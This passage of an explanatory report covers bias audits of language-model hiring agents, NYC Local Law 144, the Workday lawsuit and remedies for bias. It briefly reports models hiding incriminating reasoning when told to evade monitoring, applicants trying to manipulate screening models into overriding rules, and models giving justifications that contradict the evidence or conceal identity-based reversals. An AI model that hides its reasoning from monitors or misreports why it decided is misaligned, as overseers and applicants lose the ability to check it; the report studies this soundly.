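People should then read a sample of the agent's outputs, ideally with the names hidden. The sample should include both pairs with the same outcome and pairs with different outcomes, because a reader who sees only the suspicious cases can't tell which features are unusual. Castleman and colleagues found models that acknowledged two applicants were equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. Readers can also miss bias. Crowdworkers who reviewed simulated behaviour sometimes accepted a gap because it matched a stereotype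 they held.

An agent's written reasoning can help show what went wrong, but reasoning with no sign of bias doesn't prove the agent is unbiased. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, not from hiring.

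A useful report gives the model version and date, the full instructions, the names, the number of pairs, the results of repeat runs, and every planned test with its interval, including those that found nothing. It also states the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The hospitals' report would then read "a gap of 0.8 points, possibly as large as 1.5, not significant after correction" rather than "no significant bias found".

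The hospitals should repeat the audit whenever they change the model, the instructions, a tool or the cut-off. Even a small change in the cut-off puts a different set of nurses close to it. The hospitals should also use new applications, because a model may have been trained on published test material. Castleman and colleagues generate new resumes from current job advertisements for this reason.

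### Does the agent pick the better nurse?

An agent that chose which nurses to advance by tossing a coin would pass every test of group differences. A bias audit therefore must also test validity, which is whether the agent responds to relevant qualifications and ignores irrelevant details.

It is hard to know which applicant is better. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide because the people who made them may have been biased or wrong. Castleman and colleagues therefore built resumes so that they knew which applicant was better. For each of 186 job advertisements, they had a model write a resume that met every requirement. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones. Finally, they asked nine models to choose the better applicant or decline to choose.

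The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly. The two figures in each cell are for resumes written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% |

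In the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose an applicant, and 7% were choices of the weaker one. Failing to choose is the safer error if a person then reviews the case, but it gives no protection if the software drops undecided cases.

When the applicants were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline, but most of the nine models still chose someone more than 10% of the time. When the models had to choose, they generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

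These tests are easier than real hiring. On anonymised resumes posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The method also treats every listed qualification as equally relevant, so it can't test how an agent weighs ten years on a ward against a specialist certificate. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### A full example

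In November 2026, Roy and colleagues combined tests of validity, order and names in one audit. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from software to medicine, and had GPT-5.6 write a resume for each that met its requirements. Adding and removing qualifications gave 15 versions per job, or 210 resumes. Fifteen specialists checked a sample of the edits, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

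Four open models then judged the resumes: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers repeated each judgment 20 times in the main runs and compared six decision formats. The ranges in the table are across the four models.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | Shortlisting fell in 2 to 12 of the 14 jobs after the loss of three required qualifications |
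| Grade from 1 to 5 | The average grade fell in 10 to 14 jobs |
| Score from 0 to 100 | The average score fell in 13 or 14 jobs |
| Checklist of qualifications | The models noticed 26% to 87% of the missing evidence |
| Choice between two resumes | The stronger resume won more often when it came second |
| Ranking of four resumes | The strongest resume did best when it came last |

A yes-or-no decision often hid a large change in the model's assessment. In one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the resume lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A yes-or-no test that misses this change would probably also miss a small effect of a name, so finding no bias with such a test is weak evidence of fairness.

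The same score can also mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax to 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. If the hospitals replaced their model and kept the cut-off at 70, their agent could become much stricter or more lenient.

The order of the resumes had a strong effect. When the stronger of two resumes came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time. These models favoured later resumes, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for the candidate who came first. The models and instructions differed, so an auditor can't assume the direction of the order effect and subtract it.

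The name tests compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. There was no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. A parallel test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron showed 29. Nemotron's median score for one surgeon's resume was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

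Roy and colleagues summarise these results as "little or no bias", which fits three of the models better than the fourth. They also mention some striking individual gaps. For example, DeepSeek scored the same weakened resume for a surgeon 30 under the name "Rahul Damor" and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". But they picked out these cases after seeing the scores, and the gaps went in both directions. A search through thousands of scores would find some large gaps even if names had no effect and the scores only varied between runs.

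Roy and colleagues also tested whether users or applicants could persuade the models to override the hiring rules, and found that clear permissions and marked-off resume text usually made this harder. The models' justifications often did not match the evidence or the decision. All 93 reversed decisions came with a new fault in the justification, such as counting a missing qualification as present, compared with only 8 of the 2,098 decisions that did not change. These figures come from deliberate attempts at manipulation, so they don't measure how often justifications are faulty in ordinary screening.

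### What developers test before release

Developers also run their own bias tests and publish results in system cards. In the test OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, a user gives a first name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o, an older model, rates whether the responses to male and female names differ in a way that reflects harmful stereotypes. OpenAI found GPT-4o's ratings consistent with people's.

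The test has over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A rate of 2% on the test would be reported as 0.2%. That factor may not be right for a newer model, which may struggle with different prompts. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes an earlier, broader version that covered four racial and ethnic groups and 66 tasks.

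Anthropic groups three tests under bias and integrity in one of its cards. Two concern politics and elections. The third is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers about groups, including genders and races.

| | OpenAI's name test | Question-answering benchmark | Audit of the hospitals' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity varies | The user's | That of people in a short scenario | The applicant's |
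| What the model produces | A reply to a request | A choice of answer | A score and a decision |
| What counts as bias | A harmfully stereotyped difference between replies | An answer that follows a stereotype | A different outcome for the same application |
| Whose instructions and tools | The developer's | The developer's | The hospitals' |

The developers' tests are useful for comparing one version of a model with the next, and a worse score would be a good reason to repeat an audit early. But the tests can't measure how many nurses the hospitals' agent would wrongly reject. A model can pass a test of loaded questions and still show implicit bias, as GPT-4 did. Testing the model alone also couldn't reveal a register lookup that fails on double surnames.

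## What the law requires of bias audits in hiring

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit the law requires is very different from the one the hospitals ran on their nursing agent, and an agent could look fair in one and biased in the other.

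### Which tools count

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation. A language model that scores job applications fits that description. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

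The hospitals' agent is covered because recruiters never see a nurse who scores below 70. If the hospitals instead showed recruiters every application and told them to give the score the same weight as references and experience, the agent would probably fall outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical software can reach different answers, so an applicant has the protection of an audit at one but not the other.

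The law covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. However, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a bank of resumes or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. If such software never shows Maria's resume to a recruiter, the law doesn't apply. The employee must also work at an office in the city at least part of the time, or the job must be fully remote and belong to an office there.

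### Who audits, and with what data

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission an independent audit of its own product and share the results with its customers, but the legal duty stays with the employer.

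Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of real people the tool has assessed. They can pool records from several employers, even if those employers were not filling similar jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide large disparities at each one. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women at a hospital, and the reverse at a retailer. In the combined data, it advances 800 of 2,000 men and 800 of 2,000 women, so the audit shows no disparity. Opaque aggregation of this kind is one of the main complaints in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits published under the law.

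An auditor may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has set no threshold for statistical significance and leaves that judgment to the auditor. It has also set no standards for test data, beyond requiring an explanation of where they came from. Paired resumes alone therefore can't satisfy the law for an established tool with enough real records, although an employer may also run them.

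The department also forbids auditors to infer race or sex, for example by guessing from a name. This avoids a source of error but leaves out everyone who declined to state their race or sex. The audit must report how many people it left out, because they can change the result. In the city's invented example, a tool advances 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 people are missing from the calculation. If 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, Black applicants' rate would fall from 84% of White applicants' rate to just under 80%. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have this effect in the published audits.

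### Groups and ratios

The law requires audits to compare men with women, seven racial and ethnic categories with one another, and the 14 combinations of sex and race. The combinations can reveal a penalty for Black men that the average for all Black applicants hides, as it did in the scores from An and colleagues. The categories come from a federal reporting form, and the rule's sample tables have no place for non-binary applicants. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

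For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The group with the highest selection rate always scores 1.00. The closest thing to a standard for the other groups is the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Three invented results show why the rule is only a rough guide.

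| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.75 | Hardly (p ≈ 0.003) |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 | Easily |
| 5,200 of 10,000 (52%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.96 | Hardly (p ≈ 0.005) |

The ratios in the top two rows are both below four-fifths (0.8), but with only 20 applicants of each sex the ratio is not statistically meaningful. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. In the bottom row the ratio is well above 0.8, yet the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and about 200 more women would have been selected at the men's rate.

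Discrimination measured with paired resumes would often look acceptable on this scale. The large American employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted roughly 25% of applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names, a ratio of about 0.92. The ratio was about 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose output was "yes" for nearly every applicant. Only the older experiment with Emily and Lakisha, at 0.67, falls below the threshold.

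A low ratio doesn't prove unfair treatment either. In the earlier example of Maria's ward, more women than men held the required licence, so a tool that made no mistakes would produce a ratio of 0.67 for men. American law allows for this, since an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A low ratio is a reason to check whether a practice meets that standard, but the check requires evidence beyond the ratio.

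Even in a large audit, one candidate can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In the city's sample table, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must justify the exclusion and still report the group's numbers.

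Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

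Hardly any employer interviews everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the audits for using measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

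### No pass mark

The city's Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool under that law as long as it publishes the figure and gives the required notices. The official guide confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. It also reminds employers that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, so a bad result can cause legal trouble under those laws.

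The employer must post the summary in a clear and conspicuous place in the employment section of its website, or behind a clearly labelled link there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people of unknown race or sex. The employer must also state when it began using the tool and keep all this online for at least six months after last using it.

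Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability, but the rule explicitly does not require the employer to provide a different process. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can start screening for any job, including one posted that day, so candidates may apply without having seen the notice.

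### What employers did

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The study explains why outsiders can't tell whether the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have sent its notices by email, put the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private to avoid a lawsuit. Only some of these are violations. The study's title refers to this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

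The published results looked good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the same study were above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, because employers had many ways to avoid publishing a bad result. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 could give the score less weight, declare the tool out of scope and publish nothing.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more. So an employer that expects a bad audit result may also have a financial reason to risk the fine.

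By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering the 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores or ranks people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results.

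### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's general information line, only three of the 12 calls were routed correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore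 weak evidence of how many employers comply. Applicants may also not know they have grounds to complain, because those who receive no notice can't easily tell whether the employer failed to send one or didn't use a tool.

The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they identified 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted their results. One company may account for several of these, and none is confirmed, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Researchers and civil liberties advocates had found all 32 through their published audits. Even employers who tried to comply may therefore often have fallen short, and the review doesn't measure how many others ignored the law.

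*Null Compliance* had said that the department could not investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law allows it to look for violations on its own initiative, which it rarely did. In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks on the audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

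These are changes in enforcement, and the rules appear unchanged since 2023. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed no amendment to the law or the rule.

### Other states, Europe and Washington

Few other governments have followed New York in requiring an outside audit with published figures. Colorado came closest to a more demanding law with a 2024 act that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. The legislature postponed the act and then repealed it in 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It is narrower and emphasizes telling people about automated decisions more than testing the systems for bias.

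Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell people that they use AI. The Act does not require a bias audit, but an employer that never tests its tool has no good way to know whether it is complying.

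California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, make that incentive explicit. They don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. A hospital group that had found and fixed a gap would be in a better position than one that had never looked, so the incentive is the opposite of New York's. Employers must also keep records from automated decision systems for four years.

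The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Developers will generally assess their own compliance, and the act doesn't require them to publish ratios by race and sex. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

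American federal policy has moved away from judging employers by unequal results. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The EEOC then moved to close the disparate-impact complaints it had received. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991. Applicants can still sue on their own, so private lawsuits now matter more.

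### Mobley v. Workday

The most important of these lawsuits is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time. Some of the rejections in the case allegedly came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), and the plaintiffs argue that this suggests no person had read the applications. Mobley's resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have indicated his race to the software even without his name or a race label.

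Workday wasn't the employer, so it was unclear whether anyone could sue it for hiring discrimination. In July 2024 the court held that Mobley could proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of its customers when they delegate screening to it (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective age claim (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

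In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' new claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it by the wrong procedure. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that the decision is not a final ruling on whether the software discriminates.

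Workday denies the allegations. In a statement reported by Claims Journal, it says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that it tests its products rigorously, and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. But software that doesn't use protected traits can still treat groups unequally if a qualification or a gap in employment is more common in one group than another. Disparate impact law exists for this situation, so the first claim doesn't settle much. Who makes the hiring decisions is harder to determine, because it depends on how each employer set up and used the software.

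The current dispute is mostly about that question. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two companies, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence that any of the features ever scored most members of the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

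Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants to any employer would therefore report rejection or silence whether or not a tool had lowered their chances, which weakens Workday's argument. A useful comparison would need success rates by group at both sets of employers, for similar jobs and applicants.

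The case concerns screening software in general. One feature compares a resume with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. The claims in the filings don't depend on whether a language model does this work, and the case provides no evidence about how models like those in the resume experiments behave. But if the court's final ruling accepts that a vendor can be liable as an agent, the same reasoning could apply to a company that sells a screening tool built on a language model. An audit under Local Law 144 would have been of little use to either side, because it doesn't have to cover age or disability.

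### Should audits be compulsory?

The best reason to require audits is that applicants can't detect bias themselves. A rejected applicant may not know whether the employer used a tool, let alone how it scored other applicants. Claims Journal's report mentions this lack of information as one likely reason there have been few lawsuits so far. An auditor with the records of thousands of applicants can find a pattern that no individual could. Voluntary testing isn't a substitute, because employers that suspect a problem have the least reason to look for it or disclose what they find.

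The New York reports are flawed, but they have been of some use because they gave researchers rates and ratios for real applicants. Nearly all the evidence on how language models treat names comes from invented applications or invented decisions. The law also created work for a new profession of auditors, some of whom have become informed critics of it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software to produce these audits, and they identify problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics.

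Opponents can reply that a weak audit is worse than none if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues cite early news stories that wrongly described the law as requiring companies to prove their software free of racial and gender bias. They also discuss the danger of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make a product look better than it is, and of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model version with the most flattering numbers. The New York rules leave room for this, because an employer may limit the records to a certain period or region as long as the audit explains the choice, and nothing stops it from calculating the ratio for several periods before choosing one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret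 it.

Another objection is that the city put the duty on the wrong party by making only employers responsible. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't examine the model or its training data, but the vendor can. An audit of one tool also misses what happens before and after the tool is used, such as an advertisement that few women see or a manager who ignores the shortlist.

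Most of these objections are to how New York wrote its law. A legislature could require vendors to take part, fix the period that the data must cover and put every report in a public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central repositories and standard formats. The legislature could also make any employer that buys a scoring tool either file an audit or state publicly why it is exempt, which would remove most of the uncertainty that *Null Compliance* describes. Protecting employers from liability for honest reporting is harder to judge, because it would encourage them to publish bad results but could also take away the evidence that a rejected applicant needs in court.

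Better disclosure would not fix the measure itself. Historical ratios show what happened to real applicants but not why. Testing with paired applications can show whether identity changed a decision, but only in the cases the auditor thought to invent. If a law required both methods, along with the employer's real cut-off and a margin of error, audits would catch the two-point gaps that the four-fifths rule misses. These audits would cost more, and no city or state has tried requiring them. *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers could not tell whether the existing law was reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring, and the audits published since then leave out the same information.

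## Which remedies reduce bias, and what they cost

The easiest way to reduce bias that an audit has found is to add a sentence to the prompt. Other remedies take more work, such as changing the text the model is given, retraining it, editing its internal calculations, or having a person review its output before a decision is made. Several of these remedies work well on the measure their designers chose, but other measures may stay the same or get worse.

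### Asking for diversity

Telling a model to avoid gender stereotypes should make it more likely to write the characters it would otherwise leave out. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on eight models in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked the models for films, podcasts and other media about a person in one of 22 roles, and compared the results with a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually fills each role.

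When the researchers asked the survey question directly, the models broadly agreed with local respondents, but the media they generated shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). Instructions reduced this shift, but the more intuitive wordings overshot towards women and made the output match local views less well. The shift was much smaller, and not significant, when prompts about the three non-Western countries were in English. A developer who tested only in English could therefore miss the problem in Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba.

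Instructions can overshoot because they specify which way to shift the output but not how far. Suppose a hypothetical instruction adds 1 to the log-odds that a character is a woman, whatever the job. The share of women would rise from 20% to 40% in one job, from 50% to 73% in another, and from 90% to 96% in nursing. There would be more women overall, but the jobs would keep the same order and male nurses would become even rarer. The model also can't balance the characters' genders across separate conversations.

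A fairness instruction can also make a model add demographic details that nobody mentioned. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) measured how often 47 models did this when answering medical questions. The rate was 0.7% without an equity instruction and 33.1% with one, and it rose in every model. With the instruction, it ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording. Most additions were harmless, since 91% were general statements about populations rather than claims about the patient, but a small subset changed the answer.

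### Choosing identities before the model writes

Ordinary software can draw each person's gender, race and age from population data, leaving the model to write only the rest of the description. This costs almost nothing to run and guarantees that each group appears in the right proportion, provided the software draws the traits in combination. If half of a town's workers are women, drawing gender and occupation separately would make about half the nurses men, even if nearly all the town's real nurses are women.

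Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, showed a problem this does not solve. They sampled 1,000 people per US state from census data on age, sex, race and state. Models then added varying amounts of detail to these profiles, from income and education to political views and a full written description, and models answered questions as these people.

The more of a persona the models had written, the further its simulated opinions drifted from real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the personas with full descriptions voted for the Democratic candidate in every state. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the training text. Several prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

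Another approach is to generate more personas than needed and keep a subset that resembles real people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) did this using answers to a personality questionnaire, and its subset matched human answers better than those chosen by two simpler sampling methods. The method needs human data on every trait it is meant to match, so a set of personas with realistic personalities could still have unrealistic politics.

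### Individual detail instead of a group label

Models write differently about a person when the prompt calls her "Ms Hernandez" rather than "a Hispanic woman". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine ways of giving five open models an identity. Surnames, and an interview format in which the persona answers questions about her background, produced the fewest group-specific words in self-descriptions. The larger OLMo 2 model, prompted in English, wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in another language when told directly to be a Hispanic person, and none when given a surname instead.

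Surnames may reduce stereotyped wording partly because models miss the racial cue. Models occasionally mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and one described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Surnames also did little to make survey answers more realistic. In the best-performing model, the average distance from real groups' answers was 0.14 with either surnames or a plain label, and 0.12 with the interview format and a stated label. Random answers would score 0.25.

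A richer alternative is to give each agent one real person's history. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built from 100 participants in a long-running British household survey. The system, LifeMem, retrieves relevant life events for each question and trains a small add-on to the model for each person, which it updates after every survey round. The table shows how far the variety of answers within groups was from the variety among real people, where zero would be a perfect match.

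| How the agents were built | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Anti-stereotype prompt | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Random life events | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Five relevant life events | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

LifeMem reduced the gap by 25% to 37% compared with a profile, while the anti-stereotype prompt widened it in two of the three models. But random events, used as a control, produced a third to a half of LifeMem's improvement. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding more varied material to the prompt, whether or not it is the right material. LifeMem also needs years of data on each person and a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be changed.

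Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on selected examples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model with separate add-ons trained on text from particular groups, such as women or older people. OpinionGPT's creators wanted to make each group's biases explicit. That could suit a researcher simulating opinions, but an employer would be unlikely to want a screening tool trained this way.

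For care records, the better remedy is to compare matched summaries. A council could have the model summarise Mrs Smith's notes twice, once with the gender swapped, and ask a social worker to restore any illness that appears in only one summary. This doubles the number of summaries the model has to write and gives the social worker more to do. It also can't catch an illness that both summaries leave out. Rickman's experiment used matched summaries to measure bias, not to repair records, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

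### Anti-discrimination instructions meet a realistic job

Early tests suggested that a sentence forbidding discrimination could almost eliminate bias in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the task more realistic. They used about 110 real IT resumes and changed the names to signal a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

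In the simple version, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a real company, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants, as it did in most of the newer models in the 14-model audit. Two of the four instructions warned against favouring either side.

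Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models wrote brief reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared with Meta's details, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, although those passages might have explained the direction of the bias.

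Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in that test and only 40% in the realistic version, which put many more applicants near the borderline. But if a name had the same effect on the log-odds of acceptance in both versions, a gap of 2 percentage points in the simple test would grow to only about 4 in the realistic one. The added context must therefore have done more than expose an existing bias.

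Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 resumes when only the identity changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume, in part by saying his experience was mostly in government.

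### Japanese resumes with and without names

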